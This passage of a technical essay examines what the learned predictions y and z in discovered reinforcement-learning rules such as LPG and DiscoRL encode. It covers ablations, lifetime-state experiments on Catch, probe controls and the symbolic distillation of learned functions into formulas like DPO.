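Veeriah and colleagues measured how much the questions helped but did not analyse what they were about. The scores don't show, for example, whether some cumulants in the object world marked the moment of picking up an object. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* shows that a prediction can be useful without being about anything a person would recognise as important, which is a reason not to infer the questions' content from performance. Its agents predicted random features of later observations after random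 sequences of actions, and they performed about as well on Atari and DeepMind Lab as agents with established hand-made tasks such as value prediction and pixel control. When these random predictions alone trained the shared layers, the agents outperformed an actor-critic agent trained in the usual way. The random questions of Veeriah and colleagues did much worse, perhaps because they always concerned the agent's current policy instead of particular sequences of actions.

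The missing analysis would be fairly easy, because the question network is a function that one can run on any sequence of screens. If a cumulant is close to 1 whenever the agent enters a certain doorway and close to 0 otherwise, the matching prediction is a discounted forecast of entering that doorway, even if a probe can also read the state's value from it. What the prediction means is specific to a moment in training, since both the question network and the policy keep changing.

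DiscoRL has no question network, and its meta-network may combine rewards and agent outputs in ways that a sum cannot express. This freedom could allow new forms of prediction, but without a question network, no part of the system specifies what the predictions mean. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* lists the lack of a "clean semantic theory" of the individual signals among the open problems.

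## Whether the rule uses its predictions

Probes can decode future entropy and large rewards from DiscoRL's predictions y and z, but agents might learn just as well without that information. An agent chooses its actions using only its policy π, so y and z can affect its behavior only through their effect on learning.

There are several reasons why a rule might not use decodable information to update the policy. The information may be a by-product, as when a prediction of the ball's arrival in Breakout also indicates when the policy will become decisive. The embedding may discard it when reducing each prediction to one number. Or the meta-network may use a prediction only to build more targets for that same prediction. The earlier two-entry prediction of scaled value would be an example of this last case if π̂ depended only on the reward. It would still pass the tests for value content, convergence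 and bootstrapping, but a tabular agent would learn the same policy without it.

### Through the policy target or through shared features

A prediction can affect the policy through the policy target π̂ if the meta-network uses y or z to compute it. With the two-entry prediction, setting π̂ to û − u made the agent more likely to step towards B before any reward arrived.

Learning a prediction can also affect the policy through shared features, the internal signals from which a neural network computes all its outputs. Suppose a shared feature h is 0.5 in some state. The agent's prediction there is u = h, and its probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), or 0.73. If the target for u is 1, learning raises h, say to 0.6, and the probability of going left rises to 0.77, even though the policy had no target. One such change may help or hurt, but over many updates the predictions influence which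 features the network has, and therefore which features the policy can use.

In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) analysed which features an agent learns when it makes predictions by bootstrapping. The policy is fixed, and each prediction is a weighted sum of a few features. In the simplest case, the agent predicts the discounted time it will spend in each state. They found that TD learning favours features that change slowly as the agent moves. If learning settles, it should settle on an invariant subspace of the transition matrix, which is a set of features whose average values at the next step are weighted sums of their present values. Among such sets, TD learning favours the one whose average values fade most slowly.

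An example is an environment with two rooms of two squares each. At every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes rooms, and it is equally likely to land on either square of the room it ends up in. A network with only two features will learn one that is the same everywhere and one that differs between the rooms. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted time in the first square is 4.32 from that square, 3.32 from its neighbour and 1.18 from the other room. With these features, the network predicts 3.82 for both squares of the first room and 1.18 for the other room. A policy that uses only these features can act differently in the two rooms but not in the two squares of a room, so the predictions help only if the best action depends on the room.

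The features an agent learns depend on how it learns a prediction as well as on what it predicts. TD and Monte Carlo learning produce the same features in this example because every move is as likely as its reverse, but Le Lan and colleagues show that the two methods usually produce different features. Suppose that from either of two states, the agent moves to the first with probability 0.2 and to the second with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and a single feature, TD learning gives both states the same feature value, while Monte Carlo learning makes it about 9% larger in the second state. On a loop of three states with two features, TD learning keeps rotating the features and never settles. So even if two update rules trained predictions with the same meaning, their agents could end up with different features.

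Le Lan and colleagues also found that starting with features pretrained on such predictions worked better than training from scratch in a four-room grid world and on Mountain Car, a standard control task. DiscoRL's targets need not be discounted sums and its policy keeps changing, so the theory can't be used to determine which features an agent learns by predicting y and z. But it does explain how y and z could help an agent even if π̂ never depended on them.

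### Discovering LPG with a value function instead

One kind of ablation removes a component and repeats discovery from the start. LPG-V, for example, is a variant of LPG that uses a TD(λ) value in place of y.

Oh and colleagues compared LPG, LPG-V and A2C on LPG's training environments, with 64 random seeds. LPG-V learns the policy update but uses a value function, as A2C does, while LPG's meta-network also controls the predictions. LPG-V did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, so learning the policy update alone brought no clear benefit. They conclude that discovering what to predict is the key to LPG's performance.

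The tabular agents in the nine environments that use them have no shared features, so y could help only through π̂. The comparison with LPG-V is therefore better evidence that the rule uses its predictions directly than a similar comparison between neural-network agents would be.

The comparison with LPG-V is weaker evidence about what y means. LPG-V replaces the 30 numbers in y with a single value, and the learned target with a fixed formula. LPG's advantage could come from information that a single value lacks, such as values at lower discount factors, or from a faster way of learning the same information. Testing a variant that received TD values at several discount factors would help to separate these explanations. If it matched LPG, leaving the meaning of y to be learned would have added little beyond what a person could specify.

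The advantage over a hand-written value function may also be limited to the training environments. On Atari, LPG's agents outperformed humans on 14 games but did worse than A2C overall.

### Discovering DiscoRL without y and z, q or p

For DiscoRL, the scale is the human-normalised Atari score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Disco57 reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so Disco57's lead over random play was typically about 14 times a human's. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on DiscoRL, also reports results for three rules discovered with fewer predictions: one without y and z, one without the action value q, and one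 without p, the forecast of the next policy. All three did worse than the full rule.

Performance fell without y and z, which shows that q and p could not fully replace them during discovery. It also fell without q, so discovery did not find a complete substitute for a hand-written value estimate. LPG-V used a value in place of free predictions, so its result does not show that giving a learned rule values is a bad idea. DiscoRL had both and did better than with either alone.

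Probing the predictions of the rule discovered without q could also show whether y becomes more like a value when q is missing, which the rule's score cannot show.

The interquartile mean can hide some effects because, with 57 games, it leaves out roughly the 14 lowest scores. If removing y and z sharply lowered the scores on ten games that were already among those 14, the mean would not change.

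A larger difficulty is that repeating discovery without y changes the whole rule. The new meta-network can learn to rely more on q, so the drop in performance understates how much the original rule used y. If two outputs carry the same information and the finished rule uses only one of them, removing that output from the finished rule could be disastrous, but repeating discovery without it would not reduce performance.

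Removing a prediction from discovery can also produce a worse rule even when the original rule doesn't use that prediction. The prediction might have helped discovery find a good policy update early on and then fallen out of use. Luck also affects the results, because discovery starts from random weights and runs at the scale of Disco57 take too much compute to repeat many times. These ablations therefore show whether a component helps discovery find a better rule, not whether the finished rule uses it.

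### Blanking the predictions on Ms Pacman

The other kind of ablation keeps the finished rule's weights and removes some of its inputs while the rule trains a new agent. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues ran this ablation on Ms Pacman in two stages. They first set y and z to zero only when the meta-network computed ŷ and ẑ, so the policy target π̂ still depended on the real predictions. Performance fell substantially. When they also set y and z to zero for π̂, performance fell further.

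The first drop measures the effect of removing bootstrapping. The agent still learns its predictions from the rewards and other signals within each trajectory, but their targets no longer use later predictions. This could hurt the agent in both ways, since π̂ would depend on worse predictions and the shared features would be trained on worse targets.

The second drop is more informative about direct use. In both conditions the meta-network computes ŷ and ẑ without y and z, so it trains the predictions in the same way. The only difference in the rule is whether π̂ can depend on them. If y and z helped only by shaping features, blanking them for π̂ should make no difference. The further loss is therefore evidence that the policy update uses the predictions directly. (The features will also diverge later, because a different policy collects different experience, but that is a consequence of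 the change in π̂.)

The predictions had already lost bootstrapping before this second drop, so its size doesn't measure how much the intact rule depends on y and z. One could measure that by blanking y and z for π̂ alone and comparing the result with the full rule. The agent would still learn its predictions with the normal inputs, and they could still shape its features, so the gap would measure direct use of predictions that still bootstrap.

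The evidence also comes from only one game, Ms Pacman, which may suit the predictions particularly well because they become confident before large rewards. Repeating the test on other games requires agents that can already play them, which researchers outside the original laboratory may not have. Luo trained 30 agents on the full Atari version of Pong with limited computation, and all stayed close to the lowest possible score, so blanking an input would have been uninformative.

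### Agents that never train their predictions

Luo ran a different test of Disco103 on Catch, a simpler game, using grids of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares. He set the weights of the y, z and p losses to zero, so agents still had these outputs but never trained them. Halfway through some runs, he reversed the effect of the actions or moved the reward. The table shows the average score over the second half of training for 18 agents per condition, with 0 for random play and 1 for perfect play.

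| Grid and change | Full rule | No training of y, z and p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, no change | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 8 × 8, actions reversed | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 8 × 8, reward moved | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 16 × 16, no change | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 16 × 16, actions reversed | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 16 × 16, reward moved | 0.42 | 0.17 |

On the small grid, the trained predictions were almost unnecessary. They may even have slowed recovery after the task changed, perhaps because the agent had to relearn predictions that described the old task. When the actions were reversed, agents without trained predictions took an average of 631 updates to return to a score of 0.8, compared with 799 under the full rule. On the larger grid, agents learned almost nothing without trained predictions. The same finished rule can depend heavily on these predictions in one version of a game and hardly at all in another, which is a good reason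 not to generalise from Ms Pacman alone.

The collapse on the larger grid has more than one possible cause. The shared layers no longer learn from the y, z and p losses, so they may lack features that the policy needs. The meta-network also still receives y and z, which now vary only because the layers below them change. These meaningless inputs may degrade π̂. Luo's test removes p as well, so the collapse may not be due to y and z.

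A small change to training would separate the effect of y and z on the policy target from their effect on the shared features. The agent could train y and z normally but block their losses from changing the shared layers. The meta-network would still receive trained predictions, but only the losses on the other outputs would shape the features. If performance stayed high, y and z would matter mainly through the policy target.

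### Why zero may be the wrong replacement

Setting an input to zero is a fair test only if zero means "no information", which is doubtful for y. Its 600 probabilities always sum to 1, so no agent can produce all zeros. Setting the softmax inputs to zero instead gives a uniform distribution, which is closer to a new agent's output but still unusual once the policy has become good. The meta-network may respond badly to such inputs simply because discovery never trained it on them.

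Suppose a rule multiplies each policy update by a number e that it computes from y. Under one version of the rule, which we can call steady, e is 2 in every state. Under a selective version, e is 1 in state X and 3 in state Y, so the agent learns faster in Y. If a blank y gives e = 0, these are the values of e under different replacements:

| Replacement | Steady rule in X and Y | Selective rule in X and Y |
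|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Value from the other state | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

Replacing the predictions with zero stops all learning under both rules, even though the steady rule doesn't use differences between states. Replacing them with their mean doesn't affect the steady rule and removes only the information that the selective rule was using. Using mean replacement on Ms Pacman would show how much of the loss came from missing information and how much from an abnormal input.

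If y is always nearly certain of one of two categories, its mean can give each a probability of a half, a prediction the meta-network may never have received. Values from other states avoid this problem because the agent has made each of those predictions, but they can mislead the rule, as in the last row, where the agent learns fastest in the wrong state. A drop in performance under this replacement combines the effects of missing and false information, so it is best to run both tests.

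Luo's experiments on DiscoRL's lifetime state show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. On Catch with rewards multiplied by 0.001, agents scored 0.83 when the state evolved normally and 0.004 when he held it at zero. In a second set of runs, normal agents scored 0.68. Agents whose state he fixed at a value copied from another agent scored 0.93 if the other agent had learned with rewards of the same size, and 0.02 if its rewards had been a million times larger. A fixed random state gave 0.44. So the rule needed a suitable state, but the agent did not have to build it from its own experience, which the zero test alone could not have shown.

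The test can be more precise for y and z if one swaps their predictions only between time steps with similar rewards, policies and action values, at about the same point in training. The swapped predictions would then fit the other inputs reasonably well. If agents still learned worse, the policy target would depend on something in y and z that the reward, the policy and q do not supply.

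## Whether the meaning stays the same across learning, settings and discovery runs

Swapping predictions between time steps and training one probe on data from a whole lifetime both rely on the assumption that the same y means the same thing at every step used. This assumption is fairly safe for LPG, because its meta-network keeps no memory between updates. DiscoRL's targets, however, also depend on the lifetime state, so an agent in the same situation could receive different targets for y early and late in its life. Luo lists other quantities that the Disco103 rule carries from one update to the next, including running averages of the advantage and of the temporal-difference error.

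### When a different y still means the same thing

The two-entry prediction (u, 1 − u) can show what such a change might look like. Suppose the lifetime state supplies a number m between 0 and 1, and the meta-network sets the target to

û = (1 − γ)[(1 − m)r + mh] + γu′

where h is the entropy of the policy. At m = 0, u is the scaled value of the earlier example, and at m = 1 it is the forecast of entropy. On the chain from A to B to C, with a policy that is random only in B, u in state C settles at 0.1 for m = 0, at 0.05 for m = 0.5 and at 0 for m = 1. The game and the policy are the same in all three cases, so u has come to predict something else.

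Most changes in y may be less radical. When the policy improves, values rise, and a prediction of value should rise with them. The rule might also change its units. Suppose the lifetime state tracks the typical size of rewards, σ, and the target is û = (1 − γ)r/σ + γu′. If σ goes from 1 to 2, u in C falls from 0.1 to 0.05, as it did when m rose to 0.5. But in A, the new units halve u from 0.081 to 0.0405, while the mixture raised it to 0.0855. A probe trained before either change would give wrong answers afterward, but after the change of units, multiplying by 2 would correct them in every state.

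The value output q provides a real example of a new code for an old quantity. In the Catch experiment mentioned earlier, Luo changed how q's categories represent a number. The usual encoding of a value of 1 puts a probability of 0.585 on the category for 0 and 0.415 on the category for 1. A linear encoding puts everything on the category for 1, and a third encoding splits the probability between the categories for 0.4 and 0.5. All three decode to exactly 1. Agents played almost perfectly with each encoding but used the categories differently, although q estimated action value throughout. (Luo made this change by hand. It was not an effect of the rule's memory.)

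### What the lifetime state changes

Luo's main experiments kept the weights of Disco103 fixed and intervened on its lifetime state while new agents learned Catch. He multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000, which leaves the best way to play unchanged. He let the state evolve normally in one condition and reset it to zero after every update in another. In a third, he left the state alone but held the running averages at their early values. The table shows the average score of 12 agents per condition at five of the seven multipliers. A score of 1 is perfect play.

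| Reward multiplier | Normal | State at zero | Averages held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

If a score of 0.8 counts as success, agents with a normal state succeeded with rewards across six orders of magnitude, compared with four for agents with held averages and three for agents with a zero state. Both kinds of memory therefore help the rule with small rewards but matter little for large ones.

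The state mattered more in some games than in others. On a version of Catch with longer episodes, the range was three orders of magnitude with a normal state and two with a zero state. On a simplified Breakout, agents kept at least 80% of their usual performance at all five multipliers tested, whether or not the state was zero. On a simplified Freeway, agents with a zero state earned almost nothing even with ordinary rewards, at 0.0001 per step compared with 0.0096 with a normal state.

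The Catch results would make sense if the state acted like σ and set the units the rule uses. At the end of the normal runs, about 99% of the variation in the state was between reward multipliers and only 1% between agents with the same multiplier. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the multiplier was the only condition that varied among these runs. The sign-log transform applied to some of the rule's inputs may explain why only small rewards cause trouble. In its usual form, it keeps the sign of x and replaces its size with ln(1 + |x|). A reward of 1 then becomes 0.69. A reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, which is only ten times larger, while a reward of 0.001 stays at about 0.001, which is about 700 times smaller.

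The transplanted states mentioned earlier came from donor agents that had learned for 400 updates with rewards multiplied by 0.001 or by 1,000. In those runs Luo clamped the state, restoring its original values after every update, but in others he let it evolve from there. These are the scores of new agents whose own rewards were multiplied by 0.001:

| Source of the state | Free to change | Clamped |
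|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same multiplier | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| Donor with the opposite multiplier | 0.531 | 0.017 |
| Random numbers | 0.684 | 0.445 |

A mismatched state does more damage if it is clamped so that the rule cannot revise it. Luo estimated the extra damage at 0.39, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.86, so clamping is clearly harmful but the size of the effect is uncertain. For new agents whose rewards were multiplied by 1,000, all six scores were between 0.99 and 1.

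The same meta-network weights can train an agent well or hardly at all, depending on the state of the rule's memory, so a full account of what the rule teaches has to specify that state. But the experiments only altered this memory and measured agents' scores. They did not decode y or z, so they cannot distinguish a change of units from a change in the predicted quantity. They do not show that the scores fell because of changes in the predictions, since the memory state also affects the policy target π̂.

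### Whether the state has to keep changing

Freezing the state early mostly did not hurt later learning, which suggests that the rule does not need to give y one meaning for beginners and another for experienced agents. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, agents whose state Luo froze after 400 of 2,000 updates scored 0.67, compared with 0.68 for normal agents. After 20,000 updates on a 24 by 24 version of Catch, agents scored 0.95 with a state frozen after 400 updates, 0.97 with a normal state and 0.79 with a zero state.

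The same held when the task changed halfway through a run. In each case Luo froze the state well before the change and then averaged performance over the rest of the run:

| Change | Normal state | Frozen state |
|---|---|---|
| Catch, actions reversed | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Catch, image mirrored | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Catch, sign of the reward reversed | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Breakout, actions reversed (game score) | 5.37 | 5.35 |

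These agents relearned the task with a lifetime state that carried no information about the change. This is the best evidence so far that a stable meaning would be enough, at least on small games, but it is indirect. The running averages kept changing, so the frozen rule was not completely constant, and in normal runs the meaning of y could drift without affecting the score.

One could test this directly, without further training, by storing a trajectory with the agent's outputs, feeding it to Disco103 with lifetime states from different points in a run, and comparing the resulting targets ŷ. If the targets were identical, the lifetime state would not affect the target for y in that situation. If they differed, one could then look for a single conversion that turns the early targets into the late ones for every trajectory. Such a conversion would exist if only the units of y had changed,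 but not if y had shifted from encoding value to encoding entropy.

### Learning alongside a partner

DiscoRL discovered its rules in single-agent environments. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 in tasks where a second agent was learning at the same time, so each agent's environment kept changing as its partner learned. The tasks included two robots flying in formation through wind, robots navigating to separate goals, and the cooking game Overcooked.

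Such a change can make an old prediction wrong even though it still predicts the same quantity. In short navigation runs, the return of a Disco103 agent and its partner rose by 1.066 over training. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with an untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.119 lower than before either had learned, so what the agent had learned was of little use without the trained partner. A value estimate that was correct with the trained partner would be wrong with the untrained one, but it would still be an estimate of value.

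Luo and Li make the stronger claim that a learning partner's changing behaviour flattened the predictions until they lost their detail. They report that the entropy of the 600-category auxiliary head stayed between 8.484 and 8.485 nats throughout training with this partner, almost exactly at their stated maximum of 8.4850.

The number cannot be the entropy of one distribution over 600 categories, whose maximum is ln 600 = 6.40. A maximum of 8.485 corresponds to about 4,840 equally likely outcomes. Luo and Li mention an "extended" distribution where they report the figure, but do not define it there. Combining the 600 categories with the eight parallel environments they used in training would give a maximum of ln 4,800 = 8.476, which is below the reported range. No whole number of outcomes fits exactly, because ln 4,841 rounds to 8.4849 and ln 4,842 to 8.4851. The maximum may be a rounded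 figure or an average over distributions of different sizes.

The figure's implications for y or z depend on how the measurement included them, if it did. If it was the joint entropy of a 600-category prediction and something else, and 8.485 was the sum of their two maximums, then the prediction must have been almost flat. Neither part can exceed its own maximum, so if the total was 0.001 below 8.485, the prediction's entropy was at most 0.001 below its maximum. If the prediction was not part of the measured distribution, nothing about it can be inferred from the figure.

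Even a flat prediction would not show that the partner was responsible. A new agent's predictions can be close to uniform before it has learned anything, and entropy would also stay at its maximum throughout if the head never learned much. The missing comparison is the same measurement with a partner that does not learn. Luo and Li trained agents with such partners for other experiments but do not report those agents' entropy alongside this result. The confidence spikes in Ms Pacman cannot replace this comparison because they came from Disco57 on a different kind of task.

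They also describe the z head as forecasting future values and observations for each action. DiscoRL's design does not specify that z predicts these things, so a probe would be needed to show that it does.

### A flat prediction can still affect learning

Luo and Li also trained agents without the auxiliary loss. The policy's entropy was 0.228 lower, and the gradients that update the policy were larger. The entropy difference has a p-value of 0.00049, the smallest their test can give with 12 pairs of runs, so entropy must have fallen in every pair. They describe this as a collapse of the policy that the auxiliary head normally prevents. A fall of 0.228 reduces the effective number of actions by about 20%, for instance from 3 to 2.4. The effect is consistent, but "collapse" is a strong word for it without knowing how high the entropy was with the auxiliary loss.

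A prediction with almost no detail might still matter because the individual targets are sharp but contradict each other. With the earlier mix of targets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the prediction is flat, but under a loss like the one for q, each update still pushes the two softmax inputs by 0.4 in opposite directions. These pushes cancel on average, but each one disturbs the layers that the prediction shares with the policy, which could keep the policy from becoming certain too soon. The head would then help the agent without encoding anything useful, and its benefit would not be evidence that its meaning had stayed the same in a new setting.

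### Rules discovered on other environments

The evidence on what y and z encode comes from more than one rule. The probes of future entropy and large rewards examined Disco57, while the studies by Luo and by Luo and Li examined Disco103. Combining their results assumes that y and z encode much the same things under both rules. This is plausible because Disco103's environments include the 57 Atari games, but it has not been tested.

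In another discovery run, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used 57 grid worlds, the same number of environments as for Disco57. The resulting rule performed much worse on Atari than Disco57, so the number of environments cannot explain the difference. Scores alone cannot show whether the grid-world rule teaches predictions that are less relevant to Atari, teaches the same predictions less accurately, or teaches useful predictions but updates the policy from them poorly.

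GREMLIN, Gaspard's small-scale discovery run, used randomly generated games. A random neural network determines how a state of 32 numbers changes after each of four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a second random network, and the other half depends on a random score for the next state. Every episode lasts 128 steps. The table shows how new agents performed on six games designed by people after four million steps of training.

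| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did better than the untrained rule in all six games, so something it learned on random games carries over to them. It did worse than Disco103 in every game except Breakout.

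GREMLIN's predictions may differ from Disco103's. Gaspard notes that because GREMLIN's training games give rewards at every step, they may contain few problems that require looking far ahead. If so, making y carry information about distant events would have helped little during discovery. The results on Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum for a long time before it can reach the goal, are compatible with this. After 500,000 steps the agents almost always failed, though four of five had learned to reach the goal by four million. Even that success may not have depended on y, because the hand-written target for q in the DiscoRL design already passes information back from later states. Perturbing later predictions, as in the bootstrapping test of Disco57, would show whether GREMLIN's targets have a shorter horizon.

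These studies compare the scores of different rules, but none compares what the predictions mean under each rule. Two rules with equal scores could train quite different predictions.

### How to compare two rules

A comparison would have to hold everything but the rule constant. Two copies of an agent could follow the same fixed policy and learn from the same trajectories, with Disco103 supplying the targets for one copy and GREMLIN for the other. Because each discovery run numbers its categories arbitrarily, the comparison should use distances between states, which do not depend on the numbering. For the chain from A to B to C, the differences in u between states would be:

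| States | u as scaled value | u as entropy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| A and C | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| B and C | 0.010 | 0.100 |

If u is a value, B lies about halfway between A and C. If u is an entropy forecast, A and B are close together and C is far from both. This pattern would distinguish the two rules even if one of them swapped u and 1 − u. However, a rule that encoded value on a nonlinear scale would also change the distances. A second test should therefore train one probe to predict the first rule's y from the second's, and another to do the reverse. If both probes succeeded on new games, the two predictions would carry much the same information. If only one succeeded, its input y would contain information that the other y lacked.

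Such results need a baseline, because two agents trained under the same rule also differ somewhat. Two rules discovered on the same environments from different random weights may differ too, and measuring this variation takes the most compute. Gaspard completed only one discovery run, which took about 616 hours of GPU time even at its small scale.

It would take less compute to start with the rules that Luo and Li have already produced. They continued the discovery of Disco103 on two-agent tasks in 48 separate runs, using four training schemes. Because all 48 rules started from the same weights, their categories may still roughly correspond. Luo and Li found that each rule's weights had moved a distance of between 2.1 and 4.9. This distance is a poor guide to meaning, since reordering the categories would move many weights without changing what agents learn. Training y under each of the 48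 rules for the same fixed policy would show directly whether the extra discovery changed what y predicts.

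## From decoded information to a definition

Comparing Disco103 with other rules can show whether their predictions carry the same information, but not what that information is. To say that y predicts a quantity X, such as the policy's future entropy, takes more than a probe that can decode X. The evidence for such a claim forms a ladder, and each step is harder to reach than the one before:

- A probe can decode X from y.
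- The probe does clearly better on y than on suitable controls.
- Changing the part of y that carries X changes the targets as X should.
- A formula for X can replace y in the update rule, and agents learn as well as before.

If X could replace y, we could call X the definition of y, at least for the rule's purposes. DQN's value estimate meets this standard automatically, because a formula already produces its target. The evidence for LPG and DiscoRL falls short of it. LPG's value regression and DiscoRL's probes compared the predictions with only a few alternatives. The perturbation test showed that later predictions change the targets, but not that they change them as any particular X should. The Ms Pacman test set y and z to zero rather than replacing them with a formula.

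### Controls for a probe

The standard controls come from research on language models, where probes read grammar from a model's internal vectors. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have memorised which vectors belong to that word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. Each word keeps the same random tag throughout the text, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. If selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

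In small games, a probe can memorise its labels. Catch on an 8 by 8 grid has at most 512 screens, because the ball's row and column and the paddle's column determine each screen. A linear probe on the 600 entries of y has 601 parameters, which can be enough to fit any labels for 512 screens, so high accuracy on the screens used to train it would not rule out memorisation.

A random label for each screen is still a crude control, because X may depend on something simple that the probe can detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate a language model's recovering states from its failing ones. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate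 but removed any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In Catch, the ball's height could replace text position in this control, since it determines how soon the paddle will matter.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, which uses random labels, may be trivial and unlike real language, because the best model for it memorises tags and guesses the most frequent one for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's power. If y distinguished every screen clearly, a probe could easily learn random labels from it, and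 selectivity would understate what y contains.

An untrained network is a useful second control. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as random vectors on part-of-speech tagging, though much more selective. For DiscoRL, the better comparison is an agent trained by an untrained meta-network, like Gaspard's baseline agents. The hand-written targets still train its q and p, so its shared layers learn something about the game, while its y is trained on meaningless targets. Both agents should see the same trajectories. Otherwise, the agent with the useless rule will mostly see screens a bad player reaches.

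The comparison should also match the width of y, the type and size of the probe, and the amount of data, although the width of y can exceed the number of independent values it contains. In Gaspard's agents for generated games, the last shared layer has 64 units, so 600 linear combinations of its signals contain at most 64 independent values.

### What a strong probe can compute for itself

The agent computes y from its observations, so y cannot contain more information about the future than they do. A probe of unlimited power could extract X at least as well from the observations as from y. Probing y therefore measures how easily a probe of a given power can extract X from it.

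Suppose a game has two actions, and the first entry of y predicts the probability of going left at the next step. This prediction is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, equally often. The entropies of these policies, scaled so that a uniformly random choice has entropy 1, are 0.47, 1 and 0.47. The best linear probe predicts 0.65 every time, which gives an R² of 0. A probe with two hidden units can fit a function whose slope changes at 0.5, so it can decode the entropy perfectly. Here y contains a probability, and the second probe calculates the entropy from it.

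Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which supports using simple probes. But a simple probe can miss a quantity that the rule uses. The embedding in DiscoRL's meta-network also has hidden units, so it could calculate the entropy from the probability, as the stronger probe did. The quantity y encodes may therefore differ from the quantity the rule derives from it. A probe on the embedding's single output number would examine the derived quantity.

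### A learned function that became a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) replaced part of a learned algorithm with a formula. They started from PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one round of updates. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The algorithm updates the policy to increase ρA − f(ρ, A), averaged over actions, where the drift function f penalises large changes.

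Lu and colleagues made f a small neural network and trained it to increase agents' final returns. To guarantee improvement in theory, they constrained f to be nonnegative, and both f and its slope to be 0 when the policy has not changed. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). Because the network depended on only two quantities, they could show its whole effect in one heat map.

Two features stood out. For actions with a positive advantage, LPO weakened the push gradually, where PPO cuts it off. For actions with a negative advantage, it stopped the probability from falling too far and even pushed it back up. Lu and colleagues wrote a formula with both features:

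- f = max(0, (ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh[(ρ − 1)A/2]) if A ≥ 0
- f = max(0, A log ρ − 0.6 tanh[(A log ρ)/0.6]) if A < 0

The algorithm with this formula is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). It makes an action more likely when the slope of ρA − f with respect to ρ is positive, and less likely when the slope is negative. The PPO column assumes the common setting, in which the slope becomes zero once ρ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

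| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | Slope in PPO | Slope in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

In simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each, DPO matched LPO's performance, and both beat PPO in most tasks, although discovery had used only one of those tasks. Agents' policies also stayed more random under DPO and LPO than under PPO. The learned function had spikes in its slope near ρ = 1 that the formula leaves out, but adding them did not improve performance. Lu and colleagues concluded that the spikes were probably artefacts of the network. The formula therefore replaces the network "without loss" in terms of return, but does not reproduce it exactly.

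This success was on an easier problem than working out what y means. Every term in the formula had a known meaning from the start, since A came from an ordinary value estimate. Lu and colleagues kept the number of inputs small, partly because more would have made the function harder to analyse.

### Searching for a formula automatically

Symbolic distillation automates this kind of replacement. It runs a trained network on many generated inputs and searches for a mathematical expression that gives nearly the same outputs. Goldie and colleagues tried it on three kinds of learned algorithm and then trained agents with the resulting expressions.

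| Learned algorithm | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, all calculated from ρ and A | about as good as the network |
| A simple optimiser | 8 | struggled |
| OPEN, a more elaborate optimiser | 20 | failed |

An optimiser converts gradients into parameter changes. One of the expressions found for OPEN used only two of the 20 inputs, a running average of past gradients and random noise. It did not use the current gradient, and it changed every parameter by about 0.0004, plus noise.

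An expression that works may still explain little. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of symbolic distillation as medium because the search tends to fill expressions with constants that obscure what the expressions do. For example, one expression for the simple optimiser contains sin(cos(relu(−0.06))), which equals about 0.84.

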